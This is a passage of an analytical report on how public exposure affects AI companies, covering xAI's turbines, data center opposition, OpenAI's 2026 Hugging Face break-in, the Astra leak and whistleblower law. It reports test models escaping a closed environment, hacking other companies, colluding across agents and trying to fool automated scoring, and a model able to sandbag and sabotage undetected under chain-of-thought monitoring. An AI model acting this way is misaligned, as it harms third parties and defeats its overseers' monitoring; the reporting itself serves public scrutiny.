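A rough calculation suggests that xAI had good financial reasons to keep the turbines running. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy data firm Cleanview that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt of power. At that rate, a 30-megawatt turbine, the most common size in Southaven, would support about $820,000 to $990,000 of revenue a day. The largest fine the NAACP can ask for is $124,426 a day for each violation.

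If the court counted each turbine as one violation, the maximum fine would be about 13 to 15 percent of the revenue. In the condition p × C > V, C would be so far below V that the fine would not deter xAI even if it were certain to be caught. Comparing the fine with revenue does understate its deterrent effect, because profit is smaller than revenue. The court could also find several violations per turbine, such as a missing permit, missing controls and missing monitoring. But it would need to find about seven or eight per turbine for the maximum fine to match the revenue, and judges often impose less than the maximum.

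Waiting for a permit would have been expensive too. Mississippi took about seven months to approve the permanent turbines. At Cleanview's rates, seven months without the first 18 temporary turbines would have cost $2.1 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue. xAI probably didn't earn that much, since it was using Colossus 2 to train Grok, but it presumably thought the training was worth at least as much as renting out the chips.

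Bad publicity does not seem to have added much to C. In June 2026, with the lawsuit under way, SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public. The Pentagon, which had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million the previous summer, helped defend it in court. The neighbors were the people most upset by the turbines, and they had few ways to penalize the company other than suing it.

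An injunction is different because it would remove the benefit of continuing instead of making it more expensive to continue. This is probably why xAI and the government tried so hard to stop the case before Brown could rule on one.

### Secrecy agreements and shell companies

xAI could not hide its turbines for long once they were running. Many developers try to hide something else, which is who a data center is for, and only until they have the land and the permits. They ask local officials to sign secrecy agreements, give the project a code name and buy the land through a company nobody has heard of. They have ordinary commercial reasons for this. Landowners charge more when they know that a very rich company is buying, and competitors can learn a lot from where a company plans to build. But a secrecy agreement also means that residents may hear about a project only shortly before officials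 vote on it, and cannot look up how the company has behaved elsewhere.

In June 2025, the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted three to two to sell and rezone 290 acres of desert near Tucson for a large data center known as Project Blue. The buyer was a company set up by the developer Beale Infrastructure. County officials had signed a secrecy agreement and would not say who would use the site. In July, the local news site Arizona Luminaria published a 2023 county memo that named Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.

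Residents filled public meetings, mostly to complain about the water and electricity that a data center would use in a desert city. On 6 August, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the land. Beale, the developer, had wanted the annexation so that it could get city water. It then switched to a design that needed far less water and kept the same site, outside the city limits. In December 2025, Arizona's utility regulator approved a contract to supply the project with electricity.

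The city cancelled its part in the project, but the developer did not cancel or move the data center. On the response scale this is partial change, and the change was about water. It is hard to say how much the leak of Amazon's name contributed. People were objecting before they knew the name, and would probably have worried about the water whoever the customer was. The leak may have mattered more for trust, because it showed that officials had known of Amazon's involvement for two years and would not tell the public.

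Tucson still got more out of a developer in two months than Southaven got out of xAI in a year. One likely reason is timing. Nobody had built anything at Project Blue, so the developer could redesign it cheaply. The developer also wanted water from the city, which could refuse to provide it. Southaven's residents were objecting to a plant that was already running and had a regulator's support.

### How many projects has opposition stopped?

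Project Blue was one of many such fights. Heatmap Pro, a data service from the climate news site Heatmap, found that at least 25 American data center projects were cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of power. Its researchers relied on press reports, public records and company announcements, so they may have missed projects that developers dropped quietly. They also had to judge whether opposition caused each cancellation, since a developer might instead have lost its financing or failed to get a grid connection.

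Data Center Watch found that opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Its combined total for the next three months alone was $98 billion. These totals depend heavily on a few giant projects, whose announced prices may never have been realistic, and a delay of a few months counts as much as one of several years, so the number of cancelled projects is a better measure of what opposition has stopped.

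Both sources have more to offer clients if opposition to data centers looks like a serious risk. Heatmap Pro sells developers information about local opposition, and Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a security company that works for AI firms. This interest is no reason to think they invented cases, since most can be checked against local news, but it might influence how they classify doubtful ones.

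Both counts also predate the latest wave of opposition. In elections on 3 November 2026, voters across the United States overwhelmingly rejected data center projects and initiatives, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026). Musk had announced two more data centers at the Southaven site the week before.

Most of this opposition was not a response to exposure in the sense used here. People usually object because they have learned, often from a legally required notice, that someone wants to build a data center near them. Secrecy agreements make exposure more important, because without a leak or a records request the public may learn too little or learn it too late. But a town that votes down a fully disclosed project is using its power over land, which it would have without any investigative work.

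### Pollution, location or compute?

Exposure had some effect on pollution in Memphis and Southaven, but the result is mixed. xAI now has permits for 15 turbines in Memphis and 41 in Southaven, with limits on their emissions, and a schedule for removing the rest. But by October, Earthjustice estimated that the Southaven plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, compared with about 1,700 tons when the NAACP sued, because xAI had added so many turbines since.

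Exposure can also affect where data centers are built. A developer that loses a vote in one county can apply in the next, and developers often explore several sites for a single data center. Some of the 4.7 gigawatts of cancelled projects will have moved elsewhere, and some would never have been built, so the figure is not a measure of lost computing capacity. Moving still takes time, and if enough places refuse, developers may run short of sites with good access to power. Neither count was designed to measure the effect on total capacity, which would require comparing the capacity companies planned to have by a given date with what they got.

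There is little sign so far that exposure has reduced xAI's compute. The company was adding turbines to run more chips. Of the 69 temporary turbines in Southaven, 42 arrived after the EPA's statement, and 32 of those came after the NAACP had sued. xAI is now replacing the temporary turbines with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant, and in November Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reported on new, permitted generators at the site. None of the complaints was about what xAI was training or how large its models were, so the company could meet every demand in the NAACP's lawsuit and still run the same training on cleaner electricity.

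The injunction could change this, at least for a while. Going by Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, a 30-megawatt turbine can power roughly 36,000 H100-equivalents. The 42 temporary turbines that may stay into 2027 are together expected to produce about 1,200 megawatts, close to what all the computers at Colossus 2 can use. If Brown orders xAI to switch them off before the permanent plant is ready, the lawsuit over smog could take a large part of one of the world's biggest AI data centers offline. xAI could turn it back on as soon as it had enough permitted power.

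## Has exposure ever stopped or changed an AI training run?

The complaints about xAI's turbines weren't about the models it was training, but in the summer of 2026 outsiders twice revealed details of how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was developing its models. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. In early September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had designed its next model, Astra, in a way that could make it harder to monitor. OpenAI defended the design and released Astra the same week.

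### How the break-in became public

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents (models that take actions on computers) had carried out the whole attack. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

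OpenAI did not know either. According to its technical report, published on 26 August, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity during a test of its models' hacking skills. The next day, staff looking into the alert found Hugging Face login details among files the models had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these logins after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

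On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models, the already public GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, had done it.

This was only partly exposure in the sense used here, because Hugging Face published what had happened but OpenAI identified itself as responsible. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long, though, since Hugging Face already had evidence that pointed to an OpenAI server. In the condition p × C > V, p was close to one by 20 July, and admitting responsibility the next day probably did OpenAI less harm than waiting for Hugging Face to identify it.

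### Demands for detail

The announcement left a lot out. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, one of its co-founders, both called for a much fuller account. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to investigate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided answering journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still going on. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million of compute for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

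On 28 July, OpenAI said its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. Its staff described the events at a security conference on 5 August, and the company published the technical report three weeks later.

The report contained some embarrassing facts that no outsider had published. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in the same kind of test, and OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that the models had taken over an internal software service. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. The models broke into Hugging Face within a week.

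Pauly found that Iraq admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew. OpenAI admitted more than that, but it had promised a report and would have looked bad if a former employee had later revealed the earlier warnings. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still left out the exact instructions it had given the models.

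### The outside review

OpenAI also let in three outside reviewers, Greenblatt and two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

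OpenAI first said, in July, that the models broke in to get the answers to their test. But the reviewers found that they had mostly done so to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating.

OpenAI set the period that the reviewers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The reviewers did not examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were, how well it had investigated, whether its planned fixes would work, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from most of the review. The reviewers wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of the removals they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model.

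They could not question the research model, which was responsible for most of the attack. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to analyse it. They wrote that they could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of Sol, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

Wijk and colleagues therefore provide a fairly independent account of what the models did over a few days in July. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of what it did afterwards, including the pause.

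### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July, the day it discovered its role. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and other models derived from it. This was the closest the case came to permanently ending a training run. But OpenAI had never planned to release the research model, so it gave up much less than it would have by stopping work on a product.

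The better-known pause affected models that OpenAI did plan to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on these models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for doing well. OpenAI used the time to secure its training systems and to monitor more of what the models do.

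OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. The run was still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). The hold therefore lasted at least ten days, and almost certainly no more than 39, since OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July. Smaller training runs and product work continued during the hold.

Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused any development over safety concerns. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the break-in had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI did not give a total cost for the pause but wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

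The new monitoring may cost more than the pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it covers. Over a year, that would equal 73 days of the monitored work, compared with 14 days for the pause. The comparison is rough, because the pause and the monitoring did not cover exactly the same work, and OpenAI already monitored some of that work.

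On the response scale, all this is partial change. OpenAI delayed some training and made it more expensive, then carried on.

### Did exposure cause the pause?

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had made the work more urgent. OpenAI had another reason to slow down under its safety framework, which it calls the Preparedness Framework. This policy, first published in 2023, sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

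Under this framework, a model with "High" capabilities needs enough safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capabilities needs them during development too, so if they are not ready, development has to wait. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
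- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

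The dates help to separate the two explanations.

| What OpenAI did | When | Can the finding about Astra explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the hacking test | 20 July | No |
| Stopped training and using the research model | 25 July | No, this was a different model |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Started by 4 August at the latest | Only if early results had already worried staff |
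| Slowed Astra's development | 7 August | Yes |
| Held back its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Partly |

The date in the third row follows from OpenAI's statement of 18 August, which described the two-week pause as already over. If the pause lasted a full two weeks, it began at least three days before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra. Two days before that announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at the security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in order to harden our training infrastructure". That statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the incident had little to do with the pause.

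Still, OpenAI may have meant only that the incident was not the sole reason. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same briefing that way, describing the new measures as part of a broader tightening as models became more capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave another reason when he told a journalist that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions. That reason fits the largest run best, since OpenAI said it wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended before going ahead with the run.

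The two explanations also overlap, because OpenAI's models had become very good at hacking, which led both to the incident and to Astra's rating. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the break-in itself as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. On 19 July, another research model from Astra's family gained control of some of OpenAI's own systems during a test, though it had no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

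After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic found that its own models had also got into real systems during tests. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause in February, and in August it said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A publicly known break-in is not always enough to make a developer pause, and OpenAI's written commitment may have influenced its decision. But Anthropic's case was milder, because it had given its models internet access by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had escaped from a closed environment. Anthropic also reported the problem itself.

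Even if the break-in caused the pause, OpenAI might have paused without the publicity. A company that finds its models attacking other companies and its own servers has good reason to stop and fix its security, whether or not anyone else knows. The best evidence that publicity mattered is that OpenAI did much less before the attack on Hugging Face became public. When staff found on 5 July that models had taken over an internal service, they interrupted the hacking tests for about two days. After the attack became public, OpenAI stopped work for weeks and invited outsiders in.

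However, the second incident was also much worse, because the models had harmed another company. Separating the effect of publicity from the effect of the harm would require a serious break-in that stayed secret, and the public would not normally hear of one. Other pressures may have contributed. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause.

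The incident therefore best explains what OpenAI did in July, and probably the two-week pause as well. The framework explains why OpenAI slowed Astra in particular. The clearest effects of publicity are the technical report and the outside review, which people had publicly demanded and OpenAI did not need in order to fix its systems.

### The Astra leak

Much of OpenAI's new monitoring relied on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as text before it answers. Automated monitors can read this text and raise the alarm if it shows the model planning something it shouldn't. On about 1 September, a story in The Information, *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, suggested that Astra would no longer write out some of its reasoning.

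The technique is called recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is called a looped transformer. An ordinary language model passes data through a stack of layers of calculations and then produces one token (a word or part of a word). A looped model passes the data through some of the layers several times before producing the token. Each pass produces a set of numbers that people cannot read.

A hypothetical 60-layer model that runs its middle 20 layers three times does 100 layers' worth of calculation for each token (20 + 60 + 20), up from 60. A problem that needs 6,000 layers' worth of calculation in sequence would take the ordinary model at least 100 tokens, but the looped model could do it in 60. A monitor would have less text to read, and the model would do more calculation between one token and the next.

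Looped models are attractive because they could cost less to run. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that they have matched ordinary models in studies while using 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Business customers had been complaining about how much the best models cost to run.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI had apparently crossed one of the AI industry's few "redlines". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that OpenAI and its outside reviewers had needed the models' chains of thought to work out what happened at Hugging Face. Several others worried less about Astra than about what would come next. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, warned that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI did not. TNW's *Astra appears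 to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head".

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, doesn't think the technique is so different. He notes that ordinary layers also do calculations nobody can read, and that looping does not in itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning. A looped model may write out less of it, but so may a bigger model. If he is right, what matters is how much computation Astra does between tokens, which OpenAI had not published.

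OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cared deeply about being able to monitor its models' reasoning. He and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable. Pachocki blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm and worried that it could start a race in which other developers stopped caring whether anyone could monitor their models. He promised more details of the design later. This is disclosure with some denial on the response scale, since OpenAI's researchers discussed the technique but disputed The Information's interpretation of it.

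OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI added that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. The overview does not mention recurrent depth, so readers could not tell from it whether that design made Astra harder to monitor.

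The leak probably did not cause this disclosure. OpenAI could hardly have run and written up all these tests in two or three days, and on 1 September it had already promised to publish its safety results when Astra came out. Pachocki had also co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report how well outsiders could monitor their models' reasoning. The leak did reveal the design and got OpenAI's researchers to discuss it in public. There is no sign that the leak delayed the release or changed the model.

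### Why only one case led to a pause

The biggest difference between the two cases was probably how much OpenAI would have had to give up. When it paused training in July or August, it lost a few weeks but could continue with the same models. By September, Astra was finished. The looping was part of its structure, so removing it would probably have meant repeating much of the training, and OpenAI would have lost the savings that made the technique attractive. The value still to come, which is part of the condition for stopping after exposure, was therefore far greater in the second case. Tucson likewise got more from a developer that had not started building than Southaven got from one that had.

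OpenAI also had its own reasons to want some of the changes it made after the break-in. Its models had damaged its systems, and better security would protect its research. In this respect, the pause was like repairing a leaking gas pipeline, which can benefit the company that repairs it. But recurrent depth was not a fault that OpenAI wanted to fix.

The attack on Hugging Face had a victim with detailed records, and nobody needed a technical argument to see that it was wrong. The Astra leak concerned a risk that might become serious later, and experts disagreed about how big it was. OpenAI had no written rule against looping that was comparable to the Critical clause. Adler's "redline" was an informal understanding among researchers, and OpenAI could argue that it had not crossed it.

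OpenAI may also have been right that its use of the technique was not very dangerous. If so, explaining the design was a reasonable response, and the lack of a pause is weak evidence of how sensitive the company is to exposure. The details that Pachocki promised would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI was right.

### What images of data centers would have missed

Satellite images would not have revealed either story. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chips were running a test the company had started on purpose, and the building would have looked the same whether or not the models stuck to their task. A data center also looks the same whether or not the model running inside it sends data through some layers more than once.

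Images would probably not have shown the pause either. OpenAI kept doing smaller training runs and serving customers, so the fans on the roofs would have kept turning. A power meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues propose might have detected that a large run had stopped, and could help inspectors check a company's announced pause. But reinforcement learning might be harder to recognise than the training runs they simulated, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which is similar to answering customers. Inspectors also could not learn from the meter why the run had stopped.

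Hugging Face discovered the break-in because it happened on its own servers. The models' earlier misbehaviour, in May and June, took place mostly inside OpenAI's systems, where there was no outside victim to report it. OpenAI's staff noticed some of it at the time, but the public heard about it only in August, when OpenAI chose to describe it.

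## Can employees force an AI company to change course?

Some OpenAI staff knew that its models were misbehaving in tests about two months before the company told the public. Employees see much that satellites and power meters can't detect, such as training methods, test results and the arguments before a release. They can expose what they see, and they can also respond to exposure by leaving or refusing to do the work, which hurts the company.

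### Weapons technicians and AI researchers

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and a description of its weapons work to London's Sunday Times in 1986. Before the paper published them, Israeli agents lured him to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel by ship. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country and from speaking to foreigners without permission. Israel kept its nuclear weapons, which it has never officially confirmed having.

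Most AI researchers can describe their work without risking prison, though copying a model's files may be a crime and some work for the armed forces is classified. An employee who tells a journalist that the company skipped a safety test usually risks their job, a lawsuit and a lot of money.

Even a modest difference in risk can matter when many people know a secret. Suppose 1,000 people know it, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that it comes out is

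1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

If the threat of prison cuts each person's chance of leaking to one in 10,000, the probability of exposure, p, falls below 10 percent. The numbers are invented, but the threat of prison is one reason to think p is lower for a weapons program than for an AI company of the same size.

AI researchers can also resign and join a competitor, whereas a nuclear weapons engineer who joined a rival country's program would be a traitor. AI companies constantly hire from each other, and few people know how to train the best models.

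OpenAI's board learned how much employee support mattered in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been candid with it. Abrams and Williams (2023) reported in *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* that hundreds of employees sided with Altman. About 700 of the 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors left. Even after his return, experts warned that the company could lose many of its best people, according to Hetzner (2023) in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*.

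No weapons program has faced a revolt like that. But nobody had exposed anything, and the staff used their power to defeat a board whose job was to oversee the chief executive. The episode shows that employees can force an AI company to reverse a major decision when nearly all of them agree.

### The contracts of May 2024

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement that banned them for life from criticising the company, and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the main passage of the report on his blog.

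Daniel Kokotajlo had left without signing and expected to lose his shares. After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and bore his signature. Less than a week after the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the ban on criticising it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. It said it would drop the clause from its standard contracts.

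This is the clearest case of an AI company giving way to exposure. OpenAI had hidden the clause, a journalist published it, and the company dropped it within days. The resignations of two well-known safety leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that same week probably made the story more damaging, but they do not explain why OpenAI dropped this particular clause.

OpenAI also had little to lose by giving up the clause. Once the clause was public, the company could hardly have enforced it without causing another scandal, so V, the value of keeping it, was close to zero. Keeping it would also have been damaging, because current staff had just learned that the company could threaten to take their shares too.

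Former OpenAI employees could now say that the company was reckless, but ordinary confidentiality terms still stopped them from describing unpublished research or test results. The next month, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they offered few details. They may have held back because of the agreements, but this also left readers with little to check.

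### Greg Brockman's donations

Two years later, OpenAI's staff turned their attention to the politics of the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife Anna were major donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The group campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or a halt to new data centers, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

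The group had said the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The couple paid the first $25 million. Brockman called it a personal donation, but some employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

At a tense meeting in May 2026, staff asked OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's links with the group. An employee described the meeting to the newsletter Transformer, which reported it in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a preview of a public statement, as Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. The statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), said that no outside political group spoke for the company and that OpenAI had given no money to any super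 PAC.

Ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times first reported the message on 30 September. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for his decision.

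The timing leaves some doubt. Leading the Future had said the second donation would arrive by the end of March, so it was already late when staff met Lehane in May. Brockman may have had second thoughts earlier, perhaps because staff were already complaining, or may have disliked how the group was spending the money. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of it. Still, the only reason he gave in the message was the effect on the company and its staff.

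Brockman called off a donation he had not yet made and did not rule out giving later. Leading the Future kept the $25 million the Brockmans had already given, along with $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and continued its campaigns. In July, some OpenAI staff announced that they were raising over $200,000 among themselves for the Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future. That is less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had given.

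OpenAI's claim to be separate from the group is also in dispute. Lehane had advised on setting up the group, and the head of its sister organisation, Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future denied this, and OpenAI said Lehane was no longer involved. Brockman's support had been public from the start, so outsiders could expose only these hidden connections, and OpenAI responded with denial.

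Staff may have had more influence on OpenAI's own lobbying. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from some legal liability. After employees complained, it dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. Build American AI also endorsed the stronger bill, but only after it had passed. It isn't clear how much the staff contributed to OpenAI's reversal, because the company was also seeking state laws that could serve as a model for a federal one.

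### Three dismissals

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside organisations that reviewed it.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. It told reporters that each of them had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it published no specific examples.

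The three called the explanation a pretext and accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Each reported hearing a different reason:

- Balesni said OpenAI had complained of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.
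- Korbak said he was told, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said that she had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but that it never did.

On 8 October, they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders. As Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, they denied telling The Information about Astra's design. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable and to honour the promise Altman made on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access. They also warned that abrupt firings were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

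A research leader at OpenAI replied in an internal memo, which the company gave to NPR for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said it was still committed to working with outside evaluators.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers cannot disprove accusations they have not seen. Both accounts could be partly true. Staff who work with outside investigators handle a lot of sensitive information, so they have more chances to break a rule, and a company can choose which breaches to punish.

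A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner after he had discussed safety with outsiders. Aschenbrenner said that such conversations were normal at the company and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*.

The firings could make exposure less likely even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. In the invented example of 1,000 people who know a secret, if seeing a guard walk Korbak out made each of them half as likely to talk, the chance that the secret comes out in a year would fall from 63 to 39 percent. Outside reviews could suffer too, because METR and Redwood Research needed people inside OpenAI to find and explain records, and staff may now be more careful about what they volunteer.

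### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. These laws are of limited use in AI, because much of what worries safety researchers is legal. The signatories of the June 2024 letter made this point when they asked companies not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It protects employees who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but do not have to show that the company broke the law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause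 over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report violations of SB 53.

A company may not punish these employees or use a contract to silence them. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about the problem.

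SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. It does not cover contractors, or an engineer on another team who comes across a dangerous test result. Protection also depends on what the employee discloses and to whom.

| Who hears about the danger | Does SB 53 protect the employee? |
|---|---|
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
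| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No |
| A city council | No |
| A journalist or the public | No |

Balesni, Korbak and Wang probably held the kind of job that SB 53 covers. If they could show that OpenAI fired them for raising a catastrophic risk with their managers, they might have a case. But the law would not protect them for anything they told METR, even though OpenAI had invited METR in.

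An older California law protects employees of any company who testify at a public hearing, but only when they testify about suspected lawbreaking. This matters because politicians have started asking AI staff to speak. In October 2026, New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin urged AI whistleblowers to testify while the council considered a package of AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

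Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect people, including contractors, who report dangers from AI. The European Union's whistleblower rules already go further than California's in one respect, because they can protect people who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Those rules were due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026.

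### Do shares keep employees quiet?

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which may give employees a reason to protect the company's value by keeping its secrets. That reason is much stronger if the company can take the shares away. Suppose a researcher has $2 million of vested shares, and speaking out has a one in ten chance of lowering the share price by 5 percent. The expected loss is $10,000. Under OpenAI's old contracts, the same researcher could have lost the entire $2 million.

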